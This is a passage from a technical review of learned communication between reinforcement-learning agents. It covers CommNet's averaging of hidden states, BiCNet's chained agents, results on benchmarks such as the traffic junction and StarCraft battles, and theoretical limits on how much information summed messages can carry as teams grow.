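| | Hidden state | Average of the other two | New hidden state | Probability of driving, before and after |
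|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | (2, 1) | (2.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 73% → 50% |
| Car 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 1.5) | (0, 0) | 50% → 27% |
| Car 3 | (4, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 2) | 95% → 92% |

For car 2, the readiness would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which σ raises to 0. A second round with the same weights lowers car 1's probability of driving to 27 percent, leaves car 2's unchanged and brings car 3's to 88 percent. Car 3, the nearest, now very probably goes first and the other two probably wait, although no car has received any individual teammate's state.

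### Why team size can vary and order does not matter

If the hidden states of all agents are stacked into one long vector, a round of communication is a multiplication by one large matrix T, followed by σ. For three agents, T consists of these blocks:

| | from agent 1 | from agent 2 | from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to agent 1 | H | C/2 | C/2 |
| to agent 2 | C/2 | H | C/2 |
| to agent 3 | C/2 | C/2 | H |

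A fourth agent adds a row and a column made of the same two matrices, H and C, and changes C/2 to C/3. This adds no weights, so cars can enter and leave during an episode. With hidden states of 50 values, as in most of the experiments, H and C together have 5,000 weights for any N. Without this structure, T would have 250,000 weights for ten agents and a million for twenty, and would work for only one team size.

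Dividing by N − 1 keeps the incoming vector in the same range for every team size. The sum of 19 hidden states would be much larger than the sum of two, so weights trained on small teams would respond too strongly in large ones. But the average doesn't indicate how many agents contributed to it.

The blocks also make the order of the agents irrelevant, so swapping agents 1 and 2 in the list swaps their outputs and changes nothing else. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a standard layer has this property only if all the blocks on the diagonal are equal and all the blocks off it are equal. They mention CommNet's architecture as a special case. A layer of this kind that treats all agents alike must therefore add some function of each agent's own state to some function of the sum of the others' states. The theorem doesn't cover layers whose weights depend on the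 content of the messages, as in later systems with attention.

CommNet is still used as a baseline. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its averaging as simple but limited in what it can express. This description is fair, but in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023), Vanneste, Somers and colleagues were surprised to find that averaging did better than attention in a counting game with up to 24 agents.

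### The lever game

In their first test, Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent was given only its own number and had to pull one of five levers at the same time as the others. The reward was proportional to the number of different levers pulled, so the agents had to divide the levers among themselves without advance information about which agents would be drawn.

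The score is the number of different levers pulled, divided by five. With reinforcement learning, CommNet scored 0.94, while the same network with c set to zero scored 0.59. In a second version, training showed each agent the right lever, the one matching its rank among the five numbers. CommNet scored 0.99, and the network with c set to zero again scored 0.59.

The agents trained without messages are a weak comparison because they did worse than chance. Five agents that choose levers at random pull 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.4 different ones on average, a score of 0.67. Measured from that score, the gain is about 0.27, which is a better estimate of what the messages added under reinforcement learning.

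An agent can work out its rank from an average of its teammates' hidden states. For example, one value in each hidden state could be 1 if the agent's number is below 100 and 0 otherwise. The average of that value would be the share of teammates with numbers below 100. With 128 such values, each with a different cutoff, an agent could work out its rank fairly well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that the hidden states of the agents trained on the right answers formed a smooth sequence from low numbers to high ones. They take this as a sign that the agents communicate their numbers.

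### The traffic junction

The second test became a standard benchmark for learned communication. Two roads cross on a 14 × 14 grid. At each step, a new car may enter from each of the four directions, with a probability that rises from 0.05 to 0.2 during training, up to a limit of ten cars on the grid. Each car occupies one cell and gets one of three routes at random. It can move one cell along its route or brake, and it disappears when it reaches the edge.

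Two cars collide if they are in the same cell. Each collision gives the team a reward of −10 but has no other effect. To discourage traffic jams, the team also receives a reward of −0.01 × τ for each car at every step, where τ is the number of steps since the car arrived. A car that stayed for a whole episode of 40 steps would reduce the team's reward by 8.2, which is less than the penalty for one collision. An episode counts as a failure if it contains any collision.

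A car's input consists of its identity, location and route, together with the same information about any car in the 3 × 3 cells around it. It can communicate with all other cars. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with three alternatives. In the first, the cars do not communicate. The second is the unrestricted network described above. In the third, each car draws a discrete symbol in every round, learns by trial and error which symbols to send, and receives the set of symbols that the others sent. They tried each with three types of module f: a feedforward network without memory, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned controls over what it stores and forgets. These are the failure rates, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations:

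| Failure rate (%) | No communication | Unrestricted network | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| Simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

CommNet did best with every module type, and its results varied least between runs. With LSTM modules, its messages cut the failure rate from 9.4 to 1.6 percent. Discrete symbols helped much less, which is consistent with RIAL's earlier difficulties with trial-and-error learning.

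Sukhbaatar and colleagues then varied how far the cars could see, and messages helped more at shorter ranges. Cars that could exchange messages but could not see any other car still got through without a collision about 90 percent of the time. This is the paper's clearest evidence that messages can replace missing observations, since these cars observed only their own position and route.

In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) retrained CommNet with no vision and somewhat different settings. On a version of the 14 × 14 junction, it succeeded in only 54.3 percent of episodes, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points between runs. Communication still made a very large difference, since agents without messages succeeded in 3.4 percent of episodes. But the 90 percent figure evidently depends on the details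 of training.

### The hard map

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also built an easy and a hard version. The easy version has two one-way roads and at most five cars. CommNet reduced failures in this version from 15.8 to 0.3 percent. The hard version has four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid, eight entry points with seven routes each, and up to 20 cars.

On the hard map, messages reduced the failure rate of simple recurrent modules only from 26.9 to 22.5 percent, or by about a sixth. With the same modules on the standard map, messages had removed about three fifths of the failures. The improvement on the hard map could be due to chance, since there were only five runs and the standard deviations were about six points. The variant in which cars average only the hidden states of nearby cars failed in 21.1 percent of episodes, so losing the messages from distant cars did not appear to hurt performance.

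Singh and colleagues obtained a similar result for blind cars on the hard map. CommNet succeeded in 50.2 percent of episodes, while agents trained on the same team reward without messages succeeded in 47.0 percent. The 2018 paper *TarMAC* reports a success rate of 78.9 percent for CommNet on the hard map, close to the original 77.5 percent.

The hard map probably had no more traffic than the standard one. Its entry probability ended at 0.05, so its eight entry points together let in 0.4 cars per step. If a car takes about 20 steps to cross, about eight cars are on the map at a time, far below the limit of 20. The standard map's four entry points let in up to 0.8 cars per step, enough to keep the junction close to its limit of ten. The weak result on the hard map may therefore have more to do with its long routes and several junctions, where most cars are irrelevant to each other at any given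 moment, than with team size.

### What the cars sent

Each car multiplies the average it receives by C. Multiplying each hidden state by C before averaging gives the same result, so C hⱼ can be treated as car j's actual message. Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded these vectors on the standard junction and plotted them in two dimensions alongside the hidden states.

The hidden states were widely spread, but the messages formed a few clusters, and most were close to zero. Many of the near-zero messages came from cars whose hidden states were not near zero. Although the cars nominally shared their complete hidden states, C removed most of the content. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the broadcast channel causes this, because "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand".

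To find out what the remaining messages meant, the researchers ran the junction with only two cars and recorded both cars' positions whenever one braked. Messages in two of the clusters each came consistently from a car in one particular cell, and those in a third came from a car in either of two cells. The other car tended to brake where the two might otherwise have collided. On each of the four approaches, cars sent stronger messages from one cell than from the others. The cars had also learned a priority rule under which those coming from the left never gave way.

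Training therefore produced something like a decision about when to send, although CommNet has no gate for it. Even with at most ten cars on the map, the average worked best when most cars contributed almost nothing. But a silent car still counts in the divisor N − 1, so it weakens the other cars' messages.

### Combat and question answering

In the combat task, two teams of five fight on a 15 × 15 grid. An agent can move one cell, attack a particular enemy or do nothing. An attack removes one of the enemy's three health points if the enemy is within the 3 × 3 cells around the attacker, and the attacker then has to wait a step before attacking again. Members of the other team follow a fixed rule. They attack the nearest enemy in range and otherwise approach the nearest visible one. They also share everything they see, which gives them an advantage. A battle without a winner after 40 steps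 is a draw, and the learning team gets the same penalty as for a defeat.

With LSTM modules, CommNet won 49.5 percent of battles and agents without messages 44.3 percent. The test of different team sizes used feedforward modules:

| Win rate (%) | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 29.2 ± 5.9 | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 30.5 ± 8.7 |
| CommNet | 51.0 ± 14.1 | 44.5 ± 13.4 | 45.4 ± 12.4 |

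Messages raised the win rate at every team size, by 22, 10 and 15 percentage points. The gain was largest for the smallest team, but CommNet's results varied too much between runs to show a clear trend with team size. Messages also helped when agents had a wider 5 × 5 view, raising the win rate from 60.5 to 73.0 percent.

The last test used bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks in which a program reads a short story and answers a question about it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues assigned one agent to each sentence of the story, sent the question to all of them as the first message, and computed the answer from the sum of the final hidden states. The average error was 7.1 percent, compared with 15.2 percent without communication. On one task, however, communication raised the error from 4.0 to 15.1 percent. A memory network designed for this kind of reasoning had an average error of 4.2 percent.

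Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that CommNet would "scale gracefully to large numbers of agents", perhaps with more sophisticated connections between them, and left this to future work. Their experiments offer limited support for the prediction. The lever game drew on a pool of 500 agents, but only five exchanged messages at a time. Combat with ten agents is the best evidence for the prediction, while the hard junction and the mostly silent cars suggest that more sophisticated connections would be necessary.

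### BiCNet: a chain in place of an average

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, considered CommNet's scalability unclear and objected that it treats all agents alike. Their alternative, BiCNet, arranges the agents in a line and runs a recurrent network along it in both directions. An ordinary recurrent network passes its hidden state from one time step to the next. BiCNet passes it from one agent to the next:

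- forwards: uᵢ = f(uᵢ₋₁, oᵢ)
- backwards: vᵢ = g(vᵢ₊₁, oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is agent i's input, which combines its own view with an observation that all agents share. The agent computes its action from uᵢ and vᵢ, so its action can depend on all the agents before and after it in the line. A critic with the same structure estimates future rewards. All agents use the same weights, as in CommNet, and the number of weights does not depend on N. Because agents in BiCNet don't send each other explicit messages, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that BiCNet could count as a method for learning cooperation rather than communication.

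The order of the agents now matters, which Peng and colleagues treated as an advantage. A fixed order can give otherwise identical agents different roles. Suppose two identical soldiers should attack from different sides, and either can take either side. If their inputs are the same, CommNet gives both the same probabilities, so the best they can do is choose at random, and half the time they pick the same side. CommNet can avoid this only if the input tells the agents apart, as the identity numbers did in the lever game. In BiCNet the soldiers have different places in the order, so the first can learn to go left and the second to go right.

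The disadvantage of BiCNet is that information takes a longer path between agents. In CommNet, it gets from any agent to any other in one round. In BiCNet, it takes one transfer for each position separating the two agents, up to N − 1. For 20 agents, the average is 7 transfers and the maximum is 19. At each transfer, the first agents' observations share a fixed-length vector with whatever later agents add. During training, the gradient travels back along the same path.

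Peng and colleagues tested BiCNet in StarCraft, a strategy game, with each agent controlling one unit in a battle against the game's built-in program. These are the shares of 100 test games that each method won:

| Own units against enemy units | No communication | CommNet | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 5 marines | 31% | 95% | 92% |
| 10 marines against 13 zerglings | 52% | 44% | 64% |
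| 15 marines against 16 marines | 59% | 68% | 71% |
| 15 wraiths against 17 wraiths | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| 20 marines against 30 zerglings | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The figures don't support the BiCNet paper's claim that BiCNet's lead over the second-best method starts to grow once there are more than ten agents. The lead was 7 points with ten agents (over a method not shown here), 3 and 6 points with fifteen, and zero with twenty. In 100 games, a difference of a few points can easily be due to chance. Only the 20-point lead over CommNet with ten marines is large enough to be convincing, and in that battle CommNet did worse than agents that did not communicate.

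Peng and colleagues could not work out what the agents passed along the line in StarCraft, so they tried a simpler game in which each agent saw a random number between −10 and 10 and guessed the sum of everyone's numbers. With three agents and a one-value hidden state, the agents learned to keep a running total. Agent 1 passed on a high value if its number was high, and agent 2 passed on a value that reflected both numbers.

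| Average error of the guess | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.92 | 15.32 | 19.67 |
| CommNet | 0.57 | 1.18 | 3.88 |
| BiCNet | 0.52 | 0.97 | 3.12 |

BiCNet's error was slightly lower than CommNet's at every team size, even though CommNet's averaging is well suited to computing a sum and BiCNet had to learn to add. But from 5 to 20 agents, BiCNet's error grew sixfold and CommNet's almost sevenfold, while the typical magnitude of the sum only doubled.

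In a related experiment, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to sum at most ten digits and tested them on up to 100. A network that added its inputs' representations remained far more accurate than recurrent networks that read the digits one after another. This suggests that adding representations works better than reading them in sequence when a group grows after training. However, the recurrent networks ran in one direction only, so the result does not carry over directly to BiCNet, which runs in both.

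### What hidden-state sharing demands when the agents act

A simulator runs all of these exchanges as steps in one program, but separate machines would have to carry them out over a real channel every time they act. A CommNet agent can't complete a round until it has every teammate's current hidden state, and no agent can start the next round until the previous one is finished. The slowest link therefore limits how quickly the whole team can act.

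The agents also have to send a lot of data. Twenty cars that each share a hidden state of 50 values twice per action need 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 transfers over direct links, or 38,000 numbers per time step. If each car can broadcast to all the others at once, 40 transmissions, or 2,000 numbers, are enough. A central computer could also add up the hidden states and return the total, from which each agent would subtract its own, but then the whole team would depend on that computer. By comparison, an agent in Foerster and colleagues' digit games sends one bit per step.

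The recurrent version gives the average a full time step to arrive, but the agents still need one complete exchange per action. BiCNet is more demanding because each of its two passes is a sequence of N − 1 transfers, although the passes can run at the same time, and one broken link cuts the line in two. If a hidden state does not arrive in CommNet, an agent can still average the ones it has received, although it was not trained with states missing.

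The agents must also have trained together. Joint training determines what each value in a hidden state means, and a network can use the state only if its weights fit those meanings. A car from another manufacturer, for example, could not join the team just by broadcasting its own network's hidden state.

CommNet is thus decentralised only in the sense that each agent computes its own action. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), agents must be able to communicate their internal states in real time. Wittner counts the overhead of fully connected communication, which grows rapidly with the number of agents, as an obstacle to decentralised execution. Tests of other fully communicating systems also show a dependence on a good channel. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), one such system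 reached an average reward of up to 138.5 with six agents and perfect communication, but its performance dropped sharply when the channel was restricted or the team grew.

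## Why shared hidden states become redundant and crowded in large teams

According to Zhang and colleagues, sharing hidden states is effective in small cooperative tasks but tends to produce "redundant signals and communication bottlenecks as the number of agents grows". They give no measurements to support this, and their experiments use teams of at most five agents. The claim also combines several problems. In a large team, there may be too many messages to deliver, the messages may repeat each other, averaging them may obscure the one that matters, and training may fail to teach agents what to send. Simple calculations show how fast each problem grows with team size and whether a better design would remove it.

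### Traffic

If every agent sends its hidden state to each teammate over a separate link, one round takes N(N − 1) deliveries. A hidden state of 128 values, each stored in 32 bits, has 4,096 bits, so a round takes about 82,000 bits for five agents and 40.6 million for a hundred. Other ways of getting the same average to everyone need far less:

| | Transfers, 5 agents | Transfers, 100 agents | Bits per round, 100 agents |
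|---|---|---|---|
| Separate links, N(N − 1) | 20 | 9,900 | 40.6 million |
| Shared radio channel, N | 5 | 100 | 0.41 million |
| Running sum, 2(N − 1) | 8 | 198 | 0.81 million |

On a radio channel, one transmission reaches the whole team. To compute a running sum, the first agent passes its hidden state to the second, which adds its own and passes on the result. After N − 1 transfers the last agent has the total, and another N − 1 transfers send it back to the others, so the team needs no central computer. A chain of a hundred agents would be slow, but if pairs of agents add their states in parallel, seven stages can form the total and seven more can distribute it.

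The quadratic growth in communication therefore comes from the separate links between agents, which averaging does not require. With attention, however, each receiver weights the senders differently, so the team cannot share a single total. Even if N broadcasts deliver all the content, the agents still have to compute N(N − 1) weights. Wittner concludes that low computational overhead matters when many agents interact, and that no communication method is best for every problem.

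Published traffic figures depend on the communication hardware researchers assume. Zhang and colleagues count a broadcast to n agents as n communications. In their pursuit game with five agents, a system called MAT-dec averaged 601.74 communications over 30.12 steps, or about 20 per step, which is what five agents would produce if each messaged the other four. On a radio channel, where one transmission can reach every agent, the same exchange would take only five transmissions.

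### Repeated content

Suppose three cars can all see whether a traffic light is red, and each also knows whether its own exit is blocked. Each car has one common bit and one private bit. If all three send both bits, they send six bits to convey four different facts. Each car receives four bits from its teammates but learns only two facts from them, namely whether each teammate's exit is blocked.

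With N cars, the team sends 2N bits to convey N + 1 facts. Repeated bits make up a third of the total for three cars and 49.5 percent for a hundred, but never reach half. If nine of every ten bits are common, the repeated share is 60 percent for three cars and 89 percent for a hundred. The repeated share therefore levels off as the team grows, at a value that depends on how much the agents' observations overlap.

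Some repetition is useful. If a channel flips each bit with 10 percent probability, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Averaging similarly reduces noise in measurements. If 99 robots estimate the position of the same object with independent errors, the average has an error variance 99 times smaller than that of a single estimate.

Averaging teammates' hidden states is a disadvantage when their private content matters. Suppose each value in a hidden state is the sum of a common part and a private part with equal variance. The common part is the same for every teammate, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The private parts are independent, so in a team of N agents, the variance of their average over the N − 1 teammates is only 1/(N − 1) of the variance of one. The common content, which the receiver already has from its own observation, therefore accounts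 for 90 percent of the variance of the average with ten agents and 99 percent with a hundred.

A hidden state also includes information that only its own agent needs, such as a car's memory of how far it has travelled. At a blind crossing, one bit about the other car may be enough for a good decision, but a car that shares a 128-value hidden state sends 4,096 bits. CommNet's cars learned to filter out most of this, but the filter, the matrix C, acts only after the hidden states are averaged. A sender could apply C itself and transmit nothing when the result is close to zero, which would reduce the data sent without changing the receiver's input much.

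How much agents repeat each other also depends on training. In a junction game with up to five cars, Zhang and colleagues found that the messages in five systems became less similar as training went on.

### One relevant message among many

Suppose that a car's decision depends on just one of its N − 1 teammates. Each teammate sends a number, and the numbers are independent with variance σ². Each has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in the average, so the relevant one contributes σ²/(N − 1)² to its variance, and the other N − 2 together contribute (N − 2)σ²/(N − 1)². The ratio of signal to noise is

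[σ²/(N − 1)²] ÷ [(N − 2)σ²/(N − 1)²] = 1/(N − 2).

Adding the messages without dividing by N − 1 gives the same ratio. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the average carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/(N − 2)) bits of information about the relevant one, however cleverly the receiver decodes it. For a vector of 128 independent values, the information is 128 times as much:

| Agents | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits about the relevant sender, per value | Bits in 128 values |
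|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 0.085 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1/98 | 0.007 | 0.9 |

In a team of a hundred agents, the entire averaged hidden state contains less than one bit of information about the teammate that matters to the receiver.

The calculation assumes that the irrelevant teammates send at full strength. If all but three of them send zeros, the ratio is 1/3 for any team size. Sending zeros works when most agents have nothing important to report, but not when every car has information that one particular neighbour needs, because each message is then useful to one receiver and noise to the other 98.

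Attention can help in that case. If a receiver gives half the total weight to the relevant message and spreads the other half evenly over 98 irrelevant ones, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1/98 to 98. The receiver has to recognise the relevant message and score it well above the others. Attention usually converts scores into weights with a softmax, so the gap has to be ln 98 ≈ 4.6. With nine incoming messages, a gap of ln 8 ≈ 2.1 is enough to give the relevant one half the weight.

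Softmax attention can also become less focused as the number of messages grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if scores can differ by at most δ, no item among n can get a weight above e^δ/n (at the usual softmax temperature of 1). They measured an average spread of 5.69 between scores in Gemma 2B, a language model. If the relevant message scored that far above all the others, it would get 75 percent of the weight among 99 messages but only 23 percent among 1,000. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp for sets of that size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. Agents could therefore lose focus on relevant messages when their team grows after training, even if they still send the same kind of messages.

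Averages also lose information when every message is relevant. The average is 0.5 whether one of two teammates wants to enter the crossing or 50 of 100 do. A receiver can recover the count only if it knows the size of the team or receives the sum of the messages instead. The average also doesn't show which values came from the same teammate. If each car reports whether it is near (1 or 0) and whether it is fast (1 or 0), a near, fast car and a distant, slow one send (1, 1) and (0, 0), while a near, slow car and a distant, fast one send (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), although the first pair is more dangerous. If each car also sent the product of its two values, the averages would differ.

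### How wide a sum has to be

This last example suggests that a sum can preserve more if the senders encode their information suitably. Mathematicians have studied how many values the encoding needs. In their model, each sender turns its information x into a vector φ(x), the channel adds up the vectors, and the receiver computes its answer from the sum:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

Here n is the number of senders, which is N − 1 in a team of N agents. For a fixed team size, an average is as good as a sum, because the receiver can multiply it by n.

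If the senders choose from a list of labels, a single number is enough in theory to show which labels are present. Zaheer and colleagues proved this with the code φ(x) = 4⁻ᶜ, where c is the label's place in the list. The codes for labels 1 and 3 add up to 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, with a 1 in the first and third places. The sum becomes ambiguous if several agents can hold the same label, since four agents with label 2 add up to 4/16, the same as one agent with label 1. Using base 100 solves this for 99 teammates because each digit can hold a count of up to 99.

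Numerical precision limits how useful such a code is. A 32-bit floating-point number has about 24 significant bits, and each base-100 digit takes about 6.6 of them, so the number can hold the counts of only three labels. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) concludes that the method cannot work on real hardware when the list of possible inputs is large, because the receiver would have to react to extremely small differences in the sum.

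Real-valued information needs more dimensions. Zaheer and colleagues encoded each number x as its powers 1, x, x², …, xⁿ. Suppose two senders have the numbers 0.2 and 0.6. The receiver gets their sum, 0.8, and the sum of their squares, 0.4. Since 0.8² − 0.4 = 0.24 is twice their product, the product is 0.12. The numbers are therefore the solutions of z² − 0.8z + 0.12 = 0, which are 0.2 and 0.6. With n senders, n + 1 values let the receiver recover all the numbers, but not who sent which.

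In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019), Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues showed that n values are enough, since the constant term is unnecessary. They also proved that fewer than n values cannot represent every continuous function if φ and ρ are continuous, as they are in neural networks.

Their proof uses the maximum. If a receiver can work out the largest number from the sum of the senders' codes, for any number of senders, it can subtract that number's code, find the largest of the rest, and continue until it has all n numbers. The sum must therefore be different for every possible set of numbers. No continuous function can turn n independent numbers into fewer than n values without giving two different inputs the same output, so the sum must contain at least n values.

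The theorem still allows some functions to be computed from fewer than n values. A mean needs one value if the team size is fixed and two if it varies. An approximate maximum also needs only one. If each car sends e^(ax), where x is its closeness to the crossing, the logarithm of the sum divided by a is at most (ln n)/a above the true maximum. For 99 teammates and a = 50, the error is at most about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger a reduces the error, but at a = 100 the values can reach about 10⁴³, too large for a 32-bit number. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* shows that for some other functions, using fewer than n values makes the worst error as large as if the receiver ignored the messages and always gave the same answer.

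Agents usually have more than one number to report. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proves that for n senders with k numbers each, the sum must have at least k(n − 1) values. It cites an earlier result by Dym and Gortler that 2nk + 1 values are enough. The lower bound applies even if each sender has its own encoder, so giving agents identity numbers doesn't avoid it.

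| Numbers held by each teammate | Message values needed, 10 agents | Message values needed, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 2 | between 16 and 37 | between 196 and 397 |
| 10 | between 80 and 181 | between 980 and 1,981 |

If the receiver may need any function of its teammates' numbers, a 128-value message can carry one number from each of 99 teammates but not two, because two each would require 198 values.

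Even when the shared vector is wide enough, a receiver may not be able to decode it in practice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, describe the sum as an information bottleneck and give a working encoder made of exponential functions, but note that the decoder may have to be very complex. Many networks are also piecewise linear, meaning they are made of straight-line pieces, because their non-linear function only replaces negative numbers with zero. *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (2025) shows that sums of such encodings cannot distinguish all collections of inputs. For example, if φ is a straight line between 0.49 and 0.51, two agents that both report 0.5 produce the same sum as two that report 0.49 and 0.51. Adding squares instead would distinguish the two cases, but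 the sums would differ by only 0.0002. The paper also shows that a piecewise linear code can work if no two inputs are equal and all lie within a bounded region. This condition is hard to meet in a crowded team, where neighbours often observe nearly the same thing.

Wagstaff and colleagues also tested how much width trained networks use. They had networks predict the median of a set of random numbers and varied the size of the set and the width of the sum. For each set size, the error fell as the width increased, until more width stopped helping. The width at which this happened rose roughly in proportion to the size of the set but stayed below it. They attribute the lower requirement to redundancy among the inputs, since the networks only had to estimate the median for familiar distributions. So even in a simple task, the required width grows with the number of senders, but redundancy between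 messages keeps it below the theoretical limit.

### What a sender learns from many receivers

The average also affects training, because the gradient passes through it backwards. Let gᵢ be the gradient of agent i's error with respect to the average that it receives. Sukhbaatar and colleagues divide each incoming hidden state by N − 1, so the gradient that reaches sender j through the channel is

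(sum of gᵢ over all i ≠ j) / (N − 1),

the average of the receivers' gradients. If all 99 receivers in a team of a hundred would benefit from the same change, it arrives at full strength. If only one receiver uses the message, its gradient arrives at 1/99 of its size. If the receivers' gradients are independent and point in random directions, their average is typically about a tenth as large as one of them. If half the receivers would do better with a higher value and half with a lower one, the gradients cancel and the sender learns nothing, although a separate message to each group might help both.

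Sharing hidden states makes this worse, because the sender's hidden state also determines its own action, and the gradient from that action is not divided by N − 1. In a team of 100, when only one teammate needs a piece of information, the gradient from the sender's action is weighted 99 times as heavily as the gradient from that teammate's. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained CommNet on the junction and combat tasks with RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. This largely compensates for small gradients in the matrix C, which acts only on incoming messages. In the encoder, however, RMSProp scales the sender's and teammates' gradients alike, leaving their ratio unchanged. It also cannot restore gradients that have cancelled out.

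A shared reward also makes it harder to detect better messages in large teams. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of N independent contributions with equal variance, and a better message would raise one of them slightly. The total variance of the other contributions is proportional to N − 1, and so is the number of episodes needed to detect the improvement with a given certainty. A team of a hundred therefore needs 11 times as many episodes as a team of ten.

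Messages also add noise to training. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats incoming messages as an additional random variable. The expected reward for an action stays the same when averaged over all possible messages, but an agent sees only one set of messages at a time during training.

### Averaging against attention in a counting game

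In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste and colleagues tested how well averaging and attention work as the number of agents and the variety of messages increase. At the start of each episode, the environment picks two labels from a list and gives each agent one of them at random. After one exchange of messages, each agent must say how many teammates share its label. It gets a reward of 1 if its answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Since each agent has its own reward, a shared reward does not complicate the results.

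All agents had the same network weights and sent messages of 16 values. In one version, a CommNet network averaged the messages. In the other, each agent weighted them by attention, using three additional small networks. Vanneste and colleagues ran each setting five times and report the average reward per agent over the last tenth of training. The best fixed guess in the table below is what an agent could score by always giving the most common answer, calculated by assuming that the two labels always differ.

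| Setting | Best fixed guess | No messages | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 3 labels | 0.500 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 agents, 8 labels | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 agents, 16 labels | 0.500 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 agents, 24 labels | 0.500 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 agents, 3 labels | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 agents, 3 labels | 0.196 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
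| 24 agents, 3 labels | 0.161 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Averaging was at least as good as attention in every setting. Its advantage was largest with 24 labels, although attention's scores varied widely there (standard deviation 0.153). With 24 agents, the difference of 0.018 is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.046.

Attention scored lower than averaging, although Vanneste and colleagues had expected it to do better once there were more labels than message values. An attention network can always reproduce an average by giving all messages equal weight, so its lower score must come from training. Attention also learned more slowly in all their experiments.

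**The code for eight labels.** To find out how the average could preserve so much, the researchers examined a smaller team of three agents with eight labels and only four message values. The agents used just two of the four. If the labels are numbered from τ = 0 to τ = 7 in the order in which they lie along a curve, the two values are approximately

0.083 × 2^τ + 2.026 and 3.761 × ln(τ + 1) − 0.281.

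The first value rises slowly and then quickly, while the second rises quickly and then slowly. The receiver gets the midpoint between its two teammates' messages. If the eight messages were evenly spaced on a straight line, many pairs would share a midpoint, just as the numbers 1 and 3 have the same midpoint as 0 and 4. These messages lie on a curve, where different pairs generally have different midpoints. Zaheer and colleagues' code of x and x² works for the same reason.

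The learned code had one weak spot, where the averages of two different message pairs were only 0.05 apart. According to the published message values, one pair comes from two teammates with label 0 and the other from teammates with labels 6 and 7. An agent with label 7 could therefore confuse an answer of 0 with an answer of 1. Vanneste and colleagues conclude that the agents combine exponential and logarithmic functions to avoid losing information, but they analysed only this one small case, in which each average contained two messages.

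Crowding probably doesn't explain the drop in score from 1.000 to 0.381 with more agents, because the information still fits easily into the message. With three labels, each agent can send a 1 in the position for its own label and zeros elsewhere. The average then gives the share of teammates with each label, and an agent gets the right answer by multiplying the share for its own label by 23.

The networks in the experiment could compute this exactly. Let hₗ be 1 for an agent with label l and 0 otherwise, and let cₗ be the share of its teammates with that label. A unit that computes cₗ + hₗ − 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs cₗ if l is the agent's own label and zero otherwise. If s is the share for the agent's own label and the last layer gives each possible answer k a score proportional to 23sk − k²/2, the correct count gets the highest score. This solution uses three of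 the 16 message values, so the agents fell short because training did not find it or another equally good solution.

The task itself also became harder. With 24 agents there are 24 possible answers instead of three, which Vanneste and colleagues say makes the problem much more complex. The averages for neighbouring answers differ by only 1/23, compared with 1/2 in a team of three, so the network needs larger weights to tell them apart. Agents without messages also did worse than the best fixed guess, which requires no communication. With three agents, this may be because training gave a fairly large bonus for varied answers. With 24 agents the bonus was small, yet the agents scored only 0.065 when a fixed answer would have earned 0.161, so something other than communication was evidently making the larger task hard to learn. A question with the same number of answers for every team size,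 such as whether most teammates have the same label, would separate the effect of a harder task from the effect of communicating in a larger team.

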